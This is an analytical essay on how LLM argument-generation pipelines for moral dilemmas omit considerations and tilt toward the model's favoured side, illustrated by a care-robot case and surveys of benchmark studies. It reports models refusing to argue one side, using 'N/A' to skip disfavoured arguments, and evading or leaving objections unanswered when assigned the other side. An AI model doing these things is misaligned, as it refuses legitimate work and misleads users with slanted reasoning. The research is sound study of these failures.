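For *MoReBench*, a benchmark of moral reasoning (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas. About 39% of the criteria concern identifying relevant considerations, or roughly nine per dilemma. Two arguments can cover nine considerations only if each combines several, and the scorer then gives each argument a single number.

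This limit is easy to lift. Freedman and colleagues suggest that a system could keep requesting arguments as long as each new one adds something original. That would also help reduce the reworded duplicates that inflate a side's strength under DF-QuAD. But the additional arguments would still come from the same model, so they could still leave out whatever it tends to miss.

### The "N/A" answer

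Letting the model answer "N/A" instead of writing an argument is sensible in fact-checking, since there may be no good argument for a false claim. Ethical questions usually have reasonable arguments on both sides, and the option lets the model leave out those for the side it leans against.

Suppose the generator strongly favors having the care robot tell the daughter, and outputs "N/A" when prompted for an objection. The proposal then has only its supporting argument, of strength 0.8, and ends at 0.9 instead of 0.6, which makes a hard case look easy. The deeper version of the system would also omit the two arguments it should have generated in reply to the objection.

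The prompt's wording makes the standard for "N/A" unclear. The argument must be "valid and convincing", but a note in brackets defines this as a non-zero probability that the claim is true, which is a much weaker requirement. The printed template keeps the same note when requesting an attacking argument, which should instead argue against the claim. It is also unclear what probability of truth would mean for "the robot should tell the daughter".

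Freedman and colleagues also tried a prompt that casts the model as a professional debater who argues even against personal beliefs and replies "N/A" only if unable to find an argument. They compared prompts on 400 factual claims with two models, Mistral and Mixtral. With the scoring prompt they eventually used and a neutral starting score, the debater prompt gave an accuracy of 0.591, against 0.613 for the prompt they chose. With a different scoring prompt, the debater prompt did better, at 0.634 against 0.601. These differences are small, and a designer working on ethical questions would have good reason to prefer the debater prompt. But it will also produce arguments for a side that deserves none, and the system then depends on the scorer giving them low scores.

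### Refusing to argue a side

A model can also decline without being offered the option. Bakke and Heggelund (2025) studied this in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, using HerO, a fact-checking system in which a language model first writes a hypothetical article about a claim. The system uses that article to search for real documents and bases its verdict on what it finds. They ran 500 claims through it with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and asked for articles that supported each claim, refuted it, or presented both sides.

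The model refused at least once on 94 of the 500 claims when asked to support them, but on only 2 when asked to refute them. For example, it replied that it could not assist when asked to support "5G causes COVID-19". Bakke and Heggelund suggest both that the model refuses because it treats a claim as false and that its safeguards react to potentially harmful content, but their counts do not separate the two explanations. The second is more worrying for ethical questions, because a case for letting a competent patient stop a life-saving medicine might be flagged as harmful even though many ethicists would accept it.

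The slant also affected which documents were retrieved. The supporting and refuting articles led to sets of documents with an overlap of only 0.42, where 1 would mean identical sets. The overlap for the refuting and balanced articles was 0.56, so the supposedly balanced search resembled the refuting one more closely than the supporting search did. Bakke and Heggelund summarise this by saying that about half of the retrieved documents were unique to each perspective. The verdicts changed little, however. The supporting prompt reduced the share of claims judged false by 4 percentage points, and the other two prompts changed no category by more than 0.8 points.

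That stability probably would not carry over to an argument pipeline. HerO uses the model's text to search an outside collection and bases its verdict on the documents it finds, so a refusal only makes the search worse. In the pipeline, the model's text is the evidence, and an argument the model refuses to write has a strength of zero. The figures are also totals, which can stay the same while individual claims change verdict in opposite directions.

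Newer models seldom refuse to discuss a dilemma in general terms. When Zhu and Lazar (2026) collected answers to 500 MoReBench dilemmas for *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Claude Opus 4.6 declined only one. But they asked for an open analysis, and almost all of Llama's refusals came when it had to argue for a particular side.

### Questions with only two answers

The question "Should the robot tell the daughter?" leaves out the option of having the robot first ask the father to tell her himself. The generator may well produce this option, but the tree can include it only as an objection to telling her, where it counts in favour of silence. At a strength of 0.7 it would tip the verdict, just as the medical advice did, and the robot would say nothing to anyone, not even to ask the father to tell her.

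Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, measured how much such options matter. They took 307 two-option dilemmas, roughly half adapted from film plots and the rest about decisions an AI system might face. They gave each dilemma two more options, a compromise that keeps something from both sides and a reframed option that changes the terms of the conflict. People wrote the added options for 164 dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143. Five people and 15 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families judged each dilemma.

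People chose one of the added options about 60% of the time, whether a person or GPT-5 had written it. So a system restricted to the original two options would have excluded the answer people preferred on most of these dilemmas. The models chose the added options 41% of the time when people had written them and 82% when GPT-5 had. Choi and colleagues caution that the two groups of options belong to different dilemmas, so authorship may not explain the whole gap. Still, a gap this large is a reason to be wary of letting a model both write the options and judge them.

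The extra options also changed which values the choices expressed, according to another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which classified them. In the film-based dilemmas, the share of values classified as freedom fell by 4 to 8 percentage points for the seven models whose shifts Choi and colleagues chart, but by less than one point for people. Limiting a question to two options can therefore affect which values come up, and may do so differently for models than for people.

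The models can supply the missing options. In pairwise comparisons and expert ratings, alternatives written by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3.5 122B generally did better than those written by people with graduate-level education, although there was a trade-off between how well an option was constructed and how feasible it was. The omission comes from the question, so the fix is to have the model propose options before building a tree for each. Freedman and colleagues mention this extension but did not test it.

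### Facts that nobody has marked as relevant

In one story, Ethan volunteers at a cat rescue and inspects a home that might take a cat. Boxes and bags cover the floors, and the three children are thin, with holes in their clothes. He reports that the home is unsuitable for a cat and tells his boss what he saw. She tells him to keep it to himself. The story also mentions the rain, a passing train and Ethan's height. It never uses the word "neglect", so the reader has to notice that the children may need help.

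This story comes from *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), which argues that models rarely have to pick out the morally relevant features in most moral tests, because the test writers have already removed irrelevant detail and described the rest in loaded words such as "steal" or "lie". The first experiment used 12 published vignettes of that kind. The second used 12 new ones that included plenty of irrelevant detail and did not signal which features mattered. In both, people and models named up to five morally relevant features, weighted them, explained them, recommended an action and said what else they would want to know. Nearly 600 raters per experiment compared the answers in pairs.

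The models were Llama 3.3, GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the published vignettes, raters judged four of the six significantly better than lay people at identifying the relevant features, and none worse. On the new vignettes, none was better, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 were significantly worse. The effects are modest. Raters would prefer the lay answer to Claude's about 59% of the time on the new vignettes, and would prefer GPT-4o's answer to the lay one about as often on the published vignettes.

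The reversal is evidence that clean vignettes make models look more capable than they are, but it is weaker evidence about omission. Because of the five-feature limit, the experiment tested which features a model picked more than how many it would miss. Kilov and colleagues also chose the best of several human answers to each vignette but used the models' first answers. Professional philosophers did no better than lay people in the second experiment, perhaps because they are no better at this task or because lay raters cannot recognise a more complete answer. The second set of stories was also new, so its clutter, plainer wording and unfamiliarity could each have contributed to the drop.

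A model may leave out a fact because it overlooked it in the description or because the description did not include it. In the care-robot case, the description did not mention that the father had stopped his medicine on medical advice. The generator could not have argued from that fact, but it could have produced a question about it. The models were fairly good at naming further information that might matter. Four of them did better than lay people on the published vignettes, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did so on the new ones. The generation prompt that Freedman and colleagues used prevents the model from using this ability, because it allows only an argument or "N/A" as a response.

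### What experts list and models do not

*MoReBench* measures omission more directly, by comparing what a model writes with a reference set of at least 20 criteria for each dilemma. One expert wrote the criteria and another reviewed them, and each is weighted by importance. Chiu and colleagues tested 14 models from the GPT-5, gpt-oss, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 families on 500 of the dilemmas. They mainly graded the thinking traces, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. An automated judge, whose reliability is a separate question, decided whether each trace met each criterion.

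On average, the traces met 52.7% of the criteria for identifying considerations, ranging from 32.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 69.1% for Qwen3-235B. They met 47.9% of the criteria for logical process, which covers how the considerations bear on one another, and 81.1% of those for a harmless outcome. (These averages come from the paper's table of models. Its text gives 41.5% for logical process and 77.5% for harmless outcome.) In one dilemma about using AI for mental health assistance, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to mention the patients.

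The contrast with harmlessness fits developers' emphasis on avoiding harm, but it also partly reflects the scoring, because a model can meet a criterion against dangerous advice by saying nothing on the matter but must state a consideration to get credit for it.

The models may have thought of more considerations than the 52.7% score reflects. For most closed models, the graded text was only a summary of their reasoning, which may have lowered their scores. Larger models often scored below smaller ones from the same family, and Chiu and colleagues suggest that the larger models work out more without writing it down. Any considerations left unwritten would still be missing from an argument pipeline, which can use only what the model writes.

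Experts did not meet all the criteria either. One group wrote what they considered high-quality reasoning on 30 of the dilemmas, in about 500 words each, and averaged 0.53 on a scale where a perfect answer scores 1. A second group, arguing for the opposite conclusions, averaged 0.55. These weighted scores are not directly comparable with the percentages above, but they suggest that short pieces of moral reasoning leave out much of what experts consider relevant, whether a model or an expert writes them.

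### Which moral theories the models handle well

Omissions may also follow a pattern. In a separate set of 150 scenarios, Chiu and colleagues told models to reason within a named moral theory and graded them on criteria for that theory:

- Kantian ethics, which is based on duties: 65.9%
- Utilitarianism, which is based on total welfare: 64.8%
- Virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do: 58.0%
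- Contractarianism, which asks what terms self-interested people would agree to: 56.7%

Each of the two higher scores differs significantly from each of the two lower ones. The spread between models was narrowest for the fifth theory, T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which bases morality on principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

Chiu and colleagues describe this as partiality. They tentatively attribute it to how much has been written about the first two theories, or to training on human preferences. But the experiment measured how well a model follows a theory when instructed to, and a model could be weak at virtue ethics without being biased against it. The result supports only a guess about what a generator is likely to leave out when it hasn't been told to follow a theory. In the care-robot case, it would probably mention the danger to the father's life and the duty to respect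 his request. It might be less likely to mention what a loyal carer would do, or what arrangement the father and daughter would both accept. If it left out loyalty, an audience that ranks loyalty first would have no argument to apply that ranking to.

The averages don't show how much the models differ. On virtue ethics, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.9% and Qwen3-235B scored 74.7%, so the choice of model may matter more than the general pattern.

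### Considerations that a model knows but does not write down

Zhu and Lazar think results like these reflect the test more than the models. The experts had to list criteria, while the models had to write an analysis, and a good analysis covers only selected considerations. So Zhu and Lazar asked seven models to list criteria, as the experts had, for 100 of the dilemmas. The same automated judge then checked how much of each expert list appeared in the model's list.

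| Model | Expert criteria captured in a list (%) | Score of an open answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

If these figures are right, most omissions come from how the designer prompts the model rather than from gaps in its knowledge. Requesting one short argument would then be one of the worst ways to ask, and a designer would do better to ask for a full list of considerations first and then turn it into arguments.

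The exact figures are open to doubt, though. Mistral 7B, a small early model, beat Gemini 2.5 Pro at listing relevant considerations but was far behind in the open answers. Either very small models can list nearly everything that ethicists consider relevant, or the judge gives credit for criteria so general that they fit almost any dilemma. The second explanation would also explain why the seven scores are so close.

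Zhu and Lazar next counted the criteria each side had missed, using 11 models and the 100 dilemmas where the experts' lists seemed to add the most to the models' lists. Even on these dilemmas, they counted 5,748 criteria that only a model had listed and 2,542 that only an expert had, a ratio of 2.26. Still, a model asked for a full list missed about two expert criteria per dilemma, ranging from 1.7 for GPT-5.4 to 2.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

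For an argument set, the models' omissions are more serious than the experts'. Of the criteria found only in the models' lists, 2,559 concern practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting the dilemma in a balanced way, and another 829 concern admitting uncertainty. These describe how to write a good analysis, and few of them could serve as an argument for or against telling the daughter. Zhu and Lazar accept that some of this material may not count as substantive moral considerations. Leaving out both categories on both sides reduces the ratio to about 1.4. The experts' lists more often included an action's effects on someone's career or reputation, on institutions and on relationships, as well as general duties, all of which could decide a case.

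They also argue that many expert criteria were too specific. After GPT-5.4 rewrote 44% of them in more general terms and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the changes, the average score of 13 models' open answers rose from 70.9 to 89.3. The benchmark's instructions call for general criteria, so this is a fair correction for grading an essay. But it goes too far for finding omissions, because the specific version of a point can be the decisive one. An answer can easily satisfy "Considers the father's health" without addressing whether a doctor told him to stop the medicine.

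Newer models are not clearly better at mentioning considerations unprompted. Under the original criteria, Claude Opus 4.6's open answers scored 73.0, well above Claude Sonnet 4's 63.4. But Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 71.6, below its predecessor Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 75.1. GPT-5.4 scored 70.2, about the same as Gemma 3 4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, which scored 69.7. Developers have since released stronger models, which may do better.

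### Stable lists and complete lists

The most optimistic result on distraction comes from *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), by Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, some of whom also ran the cat-rescue study. Their benchmark, MORPH-1K, contains 1,000 short moral cases written by GPT-5.4. They asked models to list every morally relevant feature of each case, with and without irrelevant additions such as an emotional story, extra details or an unrelated chat history. If the additions really are irrelevant, a competent model should produce much the same list both times.

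The eight models were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.20, GLM 5.1, Qwen 3.6 Plus, Nemotron 3 Super and Gemma 4 31B. Kilov and colleagues compared two lists by matching each feature with the most similar one in the other list and averaging the similarities. Every model's average was between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with about 0.61 for lists from unrelated cases, so the models were clearly still writing about the same moral content. A very small older model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, fell to about 0.61 under some kinds of distraction, so the measure can detect a failure.

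This suggests that 2026 models are hard to distract, but it does not overturn the earlier study. Kilov and colleagues preferred cases that scored highest for moral vocabulary, as the clearest examples of each moral theme. The distractions therefore surrounded features that the wording already marked as important. In the cat-rescue story, the wording does not mark the children's condition as important, so a model that ignores distractions well might still fail to see why it matters.

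The number of features often changed significantly even though their average content did not. Kilov and colleagues interpret this as models splitting or merging the same points, but they acknowledge that their measure may be too coarse to detect real losses. A rough calculation supports this concern. Suppose a model lists ten features for the clean case and completely loses one, possibly the decisive one, in the cluttered version. If the other nine have similarity scores of 0.86 and the lost one scores only 0.61 against its nearest neighbour, the average is 0.835, well within the range that counts as stable.

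A model can omit the same consideration every time, so even perfectly stable output doesn't show that its lists are complete. If a perfectly stable generator never mentioned that the father may be competent to refuse treatment, its lists would still match with and without the clutter, and across a hundred repeated runs. Kilov and colleagues make the same point about generic answers, which would look perfectly stable while showing no sensitivity to the case. They recommend occasionally checking the quality of the original lists, which requires a standard other than the model's own consistency.

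## How language models argue more strongly for the side they favour

A generator that lists every relevant consideration can still make one side look better than it is. Suppose that, when asked directly, it favours telling the daughter. This preference can affect the computed verdict in four ways. The generator might write more arguments for telling her, or reply only to the arguments for silence. It might word the case for telling her more concretely. The scorer, often the same model, might give that case higher base scores. And if the designer sets the proposal's base score from the model's confidence, the preference affects the calculation before any arguments are added.

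Favouring one side can be justified, since a good adviser would also favour telling her if the father were in serious danger. In most studies in this area, it is hard to separate a justified preference from one-sidedness.

### Instructions to argue the other side

A designer might hope that asking for one argument on each side, as the pipeline does, cancels the model's lean towards one of them. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) tested how well models follow such instructions. They collected 212 political issues and 3,916 writing requests, such as "write a blog about", from real chatbot conversations. They worded each issue neutrally, favourably and unfavourably ("capitalism", "capitalism being good", "capitalism being bad") and sent 636,000 of the resulting prompts to eight models from 2024. Another model classified each response on a five-point scale from purely favourable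 to purely unfavourable.

When prompts were worded neutrally, each model took one position in at least half of its responses on more than 70% of the issues. GPT-4o mini did so on 180 issues, and its position on 111 of those was favourable or unfavourable rather than neutral. It consistently wrote in favour of reducing carbon emissions and using gender-inclusive language, both of which divide Americans, but stayed neutral on the ethics of abortion.

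Instructions to take a side usually worked. GPT-4o mini wrote mostly favourable texts on 167 of the 212 issues when prompted for them, and mostly unfavourable texts on 197 when prompted for those. But on 77 of those 167 issues, and 86 of those 197, the typical text also mentioned points for the other side, which Röttger and colleagues call hedging. Hedging may be good in an essay, but in a pipeline that scores arguments, a supporting argument that concedes a point would probably score lower than one that doesn't.

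The default position also predicted how well the instructions worked. Across issues, the more often GPT-4o mini gave purely favourable responses under neutral wording, the more often it gave them under favourable wording (correlation 0.74) and the less often it gave purely unfavourable responses under unfavourable wording (correlation −0.65). Röttger and colleagues conclude that the stronger a model's default stance on an issue, the harder it is to steer the model away from that stance.

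Some of this one-sidedness is appropriate. About 25 of the issues concern crimes or hateful ideologies, and a model should not write equally well for and against domestic violence, for example. Those issues probably strengthen the correlations, so the relationship could be weaker on contested questions. The texts were also essays, poems and blog posts, whereas in a pipeline the model writes a single short argument.

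The eight models had very similar defaults. On a divergence measure from 0 to 1, no two models differed by more than 0.02 on average. Using one of these models to score another's arguments would therefore have been a poor check on the generator's lean, because the scorer would have shared most of it.

### Evidence, evasion and unanswered objections

Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, studied what a model does differently when it argues against its default. Most of their 616 participants, all adults in the UK, spoke with GPT-4o about feminism for up to twelve minutes. The researchers instructed the model to maintain that feminism has not gone far enough, instructed it to maintain that feminism has gone too far, or gave it no position. They did not tell it to persuade anyone in either of the instructed conditions. A control group recorded their views without talking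 to a model. All participants rated their views before and after on a scale from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far).

Compared with the control group, the "not far enough" conversations moved opinions by −0.96 and the "too far" conversations by +0.38. Conversations with no assigned position moved them by −0.37, which suggests GPT-4o leaned towards "not far enough" by default.

Judged by the unadjusted shifts, the model was about two and a half times as persuasive when it argued for its lean. The conversations without an assigned position are a better baseline for the effect of the instruction. Subtracting their shift from the other two leaves −0.59 and +0.75, so the two instructions had roughly equal effects. On this reading, the lean pulled all the conversations in the same direction, even when the model was told to argue the other side.

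GPT-4o's style of argument also differed between conditions. It brought in new facts or examples in 98% of the "not far enough" conversations and 88% of the "too far" ones. It hedged in 89% of the "too far" conversations, compared with 56–66% in the other two conditions, and changed the subject to avoid a point in 55%, compared with 21–27%. Gemini 2.5 Pro coded the transcripts, and its codes matched a human coder's 92.1% of the time on a test sample.

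The widest gap was in how often the model answered people who disagreed. It addressed the stated reasons of 82.7% of the participants on the other side when it argued "not far enough", but only 24.5% when it argued "too far". A generator that behaved like this in the deeper version of the pipeline would answer objections to the side it favours and leave objections to the other side unanswered.

Participants did not notice much of this. They rated the conversations about equally persuasive in all three conditions, although their opinions had moved by different amounts. Asking users whether both sides' arguments felt convincing would therefore be a weak test for one-sidedness.

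Frantzi and colleagues acknowledge that there may be fewer widely accepted arguments for "too far", whichever side the model favours. If so, some of the hedging accurately reflected a weaker case. The experiment also covers only one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired.

### Wording that moves the blame

Two texts can be equally polite and well supported but still assign responsibility differently. Han (2026), in *Auditing Stance Asymmetry in Generative Explanations*, gives an example in which the prompt asks why a woman in a workplace conflict might be judged as lacking emotional control, and then asks the same about a man. The model blamed the judgment of the woman on observers applying a stereotype, and the judgment of the man on his openly showing anger or raising his voice. A generator could treat the father in the same way, describing his secrecy as stubbornness in one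 argument and as a considered choice in the other.

Han built 32 sets of paired prompts and ran them on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini. Each set has a version that names the two social groups, a version that replaces the names with a description of each group's position, and a version that states evidence for or against the explanation. The last two test whether an apparent bias comes from the label alone or reflects a real difference in circumstances. On 12 of the 32 sets for GPT-5.1, and 11 for GPT-5 mini, a difference that appeared with the names became weaker or less stable in the other versions, so a reviewer who compared only the named versions would have overstated the difference. The remaining sets include pairs that hardly differed in the first place, so not all of them are confirmed biases.

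The result also depended on how the judging model scored the texts. Han applied three scoring methods to the same GPT-5.1 responses, where a higher figure means a larger average difference between the two sides:

| Scoring method | Groups named | Positions described | Evidence stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original single score | 0.938 | 0.531 | 0.578 |
| Score based on specific features, such as who bears responsibility | 0.656 | 0.938 | 0.984 |
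| Direct comparison of the two texts | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.516 |

Naming the groups produces the largest difference under the first method and the smallest under the other two. Human readers also had trouble. In 20 sampled cases, a second reader broadly supported the first reader's interpretation in 8 and disagreed about its object, strength or threshold in 6. In the other 6, the main problem was a pattern that a single score could not capture.

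Han presents the audit as a diagnostic prototype, so the counts don't show how common such differences are. The pairs also compare social groups, whereas a pipeline has arguments for and against an action. The sensitivity to the judge's instructions probably does carry over to a pipeline, because the scorer there is also a model with a short prompt, and the features its prompt mentions help determine which differences in wording affect the base scores.

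### Persuasive arguments and good arguments

Debates between models provide the most direct test of whether models argue better for the side they favour. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) first measured which side four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) favoured on 300 questions without an agreed answer. Of these, 250 were moral scenarios, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction, and 50 were contentious questions of opinion.

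Each model answered every question five times, in at most 50 words and with instructions not to stay neutral, and its most common answer counted as its lean. Carro and colleagues then reworded the questions and discarded every question on which any model changed its answer, leaving 145. This filter ensures stable leans, but it also removes the questions that models answer inconsistently, which may be the ones where people most want a list of arguments.

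The models then debated each other in pairs, with three turns each of about 200 words. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, read the transcript and decided which side was right. In the simultaneous format, the debaters wrote each round without seeing each other's current turn, both models argued both sides, and the judge saw the arguments in both orders. In the sequential format, the second speaker could read the first speaker's argument before replying. In another format, called consultancy, a single model argued for one side and the judge asked it questions.

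Carro and colleagues measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players by their results against each other. They treated each model as two players, one arguing for its lean and one against it. In both debate formats, all four models had higher ratings when they argued for their lean. They also won more often in consultancy when they argued for it. The size of the effect varied. In sequential debates, Claude Sonnet 4 was almost as persuasive as o3 when each argued for its lean, but Claude did so much worse when arguing against its lean that its overall rating was 6.0, compared with 107.6 for o3.

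Speaking order also mattered. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won significantly more than half of the sequential debates. Freedman and colleagues' pipeline avoids this problem at its first level because each generation prompt contains only the claim, so neither opening argument can respond to the other. Putting both requests into one conversation would bring the problem back.

The judge tended to choose the same side of a question whoever argued for it. Its most common choice per question accounted for 77.7% of its decisions in consultancy, 84.5% in simultaneous debates and 85.9% in sequential debates (an even split would be 50%). Carro and colleagues infer that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role. This may explain part of the main result, because if the judge and the debaters favour the same side, debaters that argue for their preferred side are also arguing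 for the judge's.

The same pattern could arise if models tend to favour the side that is easier to defend. One scenario is about whether a judge should take a bribe to let a guilty defendant go. Anyone would argue more persuasively against the bribe, whichever side they favoured. The models also often leaned the same way. For example, they consistently put obeying the law ahead of keeping a promise when the two conflicted. Making every debater argue both sides is a fair way to compare models with one another, but it doesn't solve this problem, because the side a model favours may still be the one with the better case. A cleaner comparison would take questions on which two models lean opposite ways and compare their arguments for the same side.

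Carro and colleagues also had GPT-5-chat compare individual arguments in pairs. Both arguments in a pair came from the same model and addressed the same question, one for the side the model favoured and one against it. GPT-5-chat was not told which was which. For all four models, it rated the arguments *against* the favoured side as clearer, more relevant to understanding the topic and better supported by evidence. The models nevertheless won more debates when arguing for the side they favoured.

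Carro and colleagues point out that lying takes effort for people and often leads to longer, more elaborate accounts, which might look like higher quality. They doubt how far this applies to language models. A simpler possibility is that the less obvious side of a question needs more explanation, and that explanation counts as relevance and evidence. Their prompts may also have contributed. In the sequential debates and consultancies, the prompts described the judge to the debaters as disagreeing with the model's lean, although the real judge had no such role. A model arguing against its lean was therefore writing for a judge described as sympathetic.

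### Which way the scores lean

The two judges in this experiment had different tasks. Claude 3.5 Haiku decided which side was right after reading a whole exchange. GPT-5-chat compared two arguments on one named quality at a time, and the correctness of their conclusions was not one of those qualities. The scoring prompt in the Freedman pipeline combines elements of both tasks, since it uses a single score for persuasive force and accuracy.

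The scorer will give higher scores to the side that the models favour if it behaves like the debate judge, and to the other side if it behaves like GPT-5-chat. Either bias could reverse a close verdict. The designer can't fix this by deducting a set amount from the favoured side without knowing which side the bias helps. Rewriting the prompt to ask about clarity and evidence instead of persuasive force might even reverse the bias. The experiment also doesn't show which kind of score is closer to the merits, because the questions have no answer key.

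*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how a model's scores for arguments relate to its opinion. It repeated four political experiments, originally published between 2013 and 2016, with ten models in place of the human participants. Motivated reasoning is the human tendency to process information in a way that leads to a desired conclusion, for example by judging an argument stronger because one's own party endorses its conclusion. The original experiments encouraged this with cues such as telling participants they would have to justify their party affiliation. Other cues encouraged accuracy, and some participants received no cue.

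The models did not respond to these cues as people had. Averaged over the studies with enough data, the correlation between each model's opinions and people's opinions across the experimental conditions ranged from −0.08 to 0.42. The models could still be one-sided, because many of the cues rely on party loyalty, and a model without an assigned persona has no party to be loyal to. The study also did not measure each model's lean beforehand or check whether the model gave higher scores to arguments for that lean.

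Two of the four experiments are more informative here because participants both rated arguments for and against a policy and gave their opinion of it. Pate and colleagues measured how strongly the argument ratings correlated with the opinions across conditions, using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 when two orderings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. In one experiment, tau was 0.79 for people and ranged from 0.38 to 0.77 for the models. In the other, it was 0.90 for people and ranged from 0.19 to 0.66 for the models.

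A model's ratings of arguments therefore don't just reflect its opinion. This is mildly reassuring for a pipeline, whose scores are supposed to add information. But it also means that a verdict computed from a model's scores can differ from the verdict the same model would give, and the computed one isn't guaranteed to be better. The measure would also miss a constant bias, because the order of the drilling conditions would stay the same if a model always added a point to the arguments for oil drilling.

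The models often gave no usable answer. Only three of the ten provided enough opinions for all four experiments, and Claude Haiku 4.5 provided enough for none. The information in the prompt affected which questions they left unanswered. If a pipeline replaces missing scores with zero and the scorer declines more often on one side, the verdict tilts towards the other.

### The model's estimate as a starting point

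The model's lean affects the verdict most directly through the claim's base score. The table shows the accuracy that Freedman and colleagues report for two OpenAI models from 2024, with the shallow version of the system (one level of arguments) and the deeper one (two levels). It also shows the accuracy of each model's estimate alone, counting a claim as true if the model is more than 50% confident.

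| Method | GPT-4o, medical exams | GPT-4o mini, medical exams | GPT-4o mini, misconceptions | GPT-4o mini, general-knowledge puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Own estimate alone | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Arguments, neutral start, one level | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Arguments, own estimate, one level | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Arguments, neutral start, two levels | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
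| Arguments, own estimate, two levels | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

Freedman and colleagues report results for 22 combinations of model and dataset. With one level of arguments, starting from the model's estimate was more accurate than starting from 0.5 in 21 of them, by about 6 percentage points on average. But adding arguments to the estimate was only about 0.3 points more accurate on average than using the estimate alone, and in 18 combinations the two accuracies were within 2 points.

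Much of the accuracy may come from the lean and little from the arguments. This is an inference from the table that Freedman and colleagues do not draw. They suggest that the GPT-4o results might show that even powerful models have limited ability to write and score arguments without special training. The two explanations are compatible, since if the arguments were poor, most of the accuracy would come from the lean.

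The formula makes this reading plausible. If the model's confidence in a claim is c, and c is above 0.5, DF-QuAD overturns the claim only when the attackers' score exceeds the supporters' by more than 1 − 0.5/c. That margin is 0.17 for a confidence of 0.6 and 0.44 for a confidence of 0.9. An attacker scored 0.9 against a supporter scored 0.4 would be enough in the second case. For confidences below 0.5, the supporters must lead instead, by a margin that grows as confidence falls. When the lead is too small, the computed verdict matches the model's initial leaning.

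However, the two methods could have reached similar accuracy with different answers, because the arguments could have corrected some of the model's mistakes and introduced about as many new ones. A neutral start doesn't remove the lean either, because the same model still decides whether to write each argument and how to score it. GPT-4o's accuracy of 0.74 from a neutral start is well above chance, but some of it may also come from the lean, through the other three routes.

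On an ethical question, researchers can rarely check whether the model's lean deserves so much influence. Suppose the model has only 30% confidence that the robot should tell the daughter, while its arguments keep their original scores of 0.8 for telling her and 0.6 for silence. The robot tells her if the calculation starts from a neutral value. Starting from the model's own estimate instead gives 0.3 + 0.7 · 0.2 = 0.44, so the robot keeps the secret even though the argument for telling her is stronger. A user can see and change the 0.3, but it comes with no reasons to examine or dispute.

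## How an argument set can be tested for gaps and imbalance

A reviewer who has only the finished argument set can check the arithmetic and truth of each argument, but needs something to compare the set with to find an omission or a bias. The comparison could be a list of arguments written by people, the same model's case for the opposite side, the model's output after an irrelevant change to the prompt, or many more samples of its output.

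### Coverage and validity

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, define two measures for comparing a model's set M with a human reference set H:

coverage = |M ∩ H| / |H|

validity = |M ∩ H| / |M|

The bars count the items in a set, and M ∩ H contains the items that appear in both. Coverage falls when the model leaves out something people listed, and validity falls when it adds something they did not list. A model could raise its coverage by listing everything that might matter, but this would lower its validity. The reviewer has to merge duplicates first, because otherwise three phrasings of one reason count as three items.

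Suppose a panel of nurses and ethicists lists ten considerations for the care-robot case. The generator writes twelve distinct arguments, nine of which match the panel's list, so coverage is 90% and validity is 75%. The twelve arguments combine to 0.8 for telling the daughter and 0.6 against, as in the original example, so the robot tells her. The generator missed only that the father stopped his medicine on medical advice. Adding that argument at a strength of 0.7 would reverse the verdict. If the generator had included the medical advice and missed that the daughter lives nearby, coverage would still have been 90%, but the robot would have reached the same verdict as with the full list.

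Calculating a coverage percentage is therefore only the first step. The reviewer should then score each missing item and either add it to the set and recompute the verdict or compare its strength with the flip threshold. The reviewer should also test items together when none of them changes the verdict alone.

A low validity score is harder to interpret because the three unmatched arguments might be irrelevant or might be good points that the panel overlooked. Zhu and Lazar counted more than twice as many criteria listed only by a model as criteria listed only by an expert, so someone has to read the unmatched arguments before dismissing them. If the panel and the generator both miss an argument, neither measure changes.

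### Overton pluralism

The Overton window is the range of views a society treats as acceptable in public debate at a given time. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) uses the term "Overton pluralism" for models that present all reasonable answers to a question instead of picking one. Researchers in this area have done much of the work on measuring coverage.

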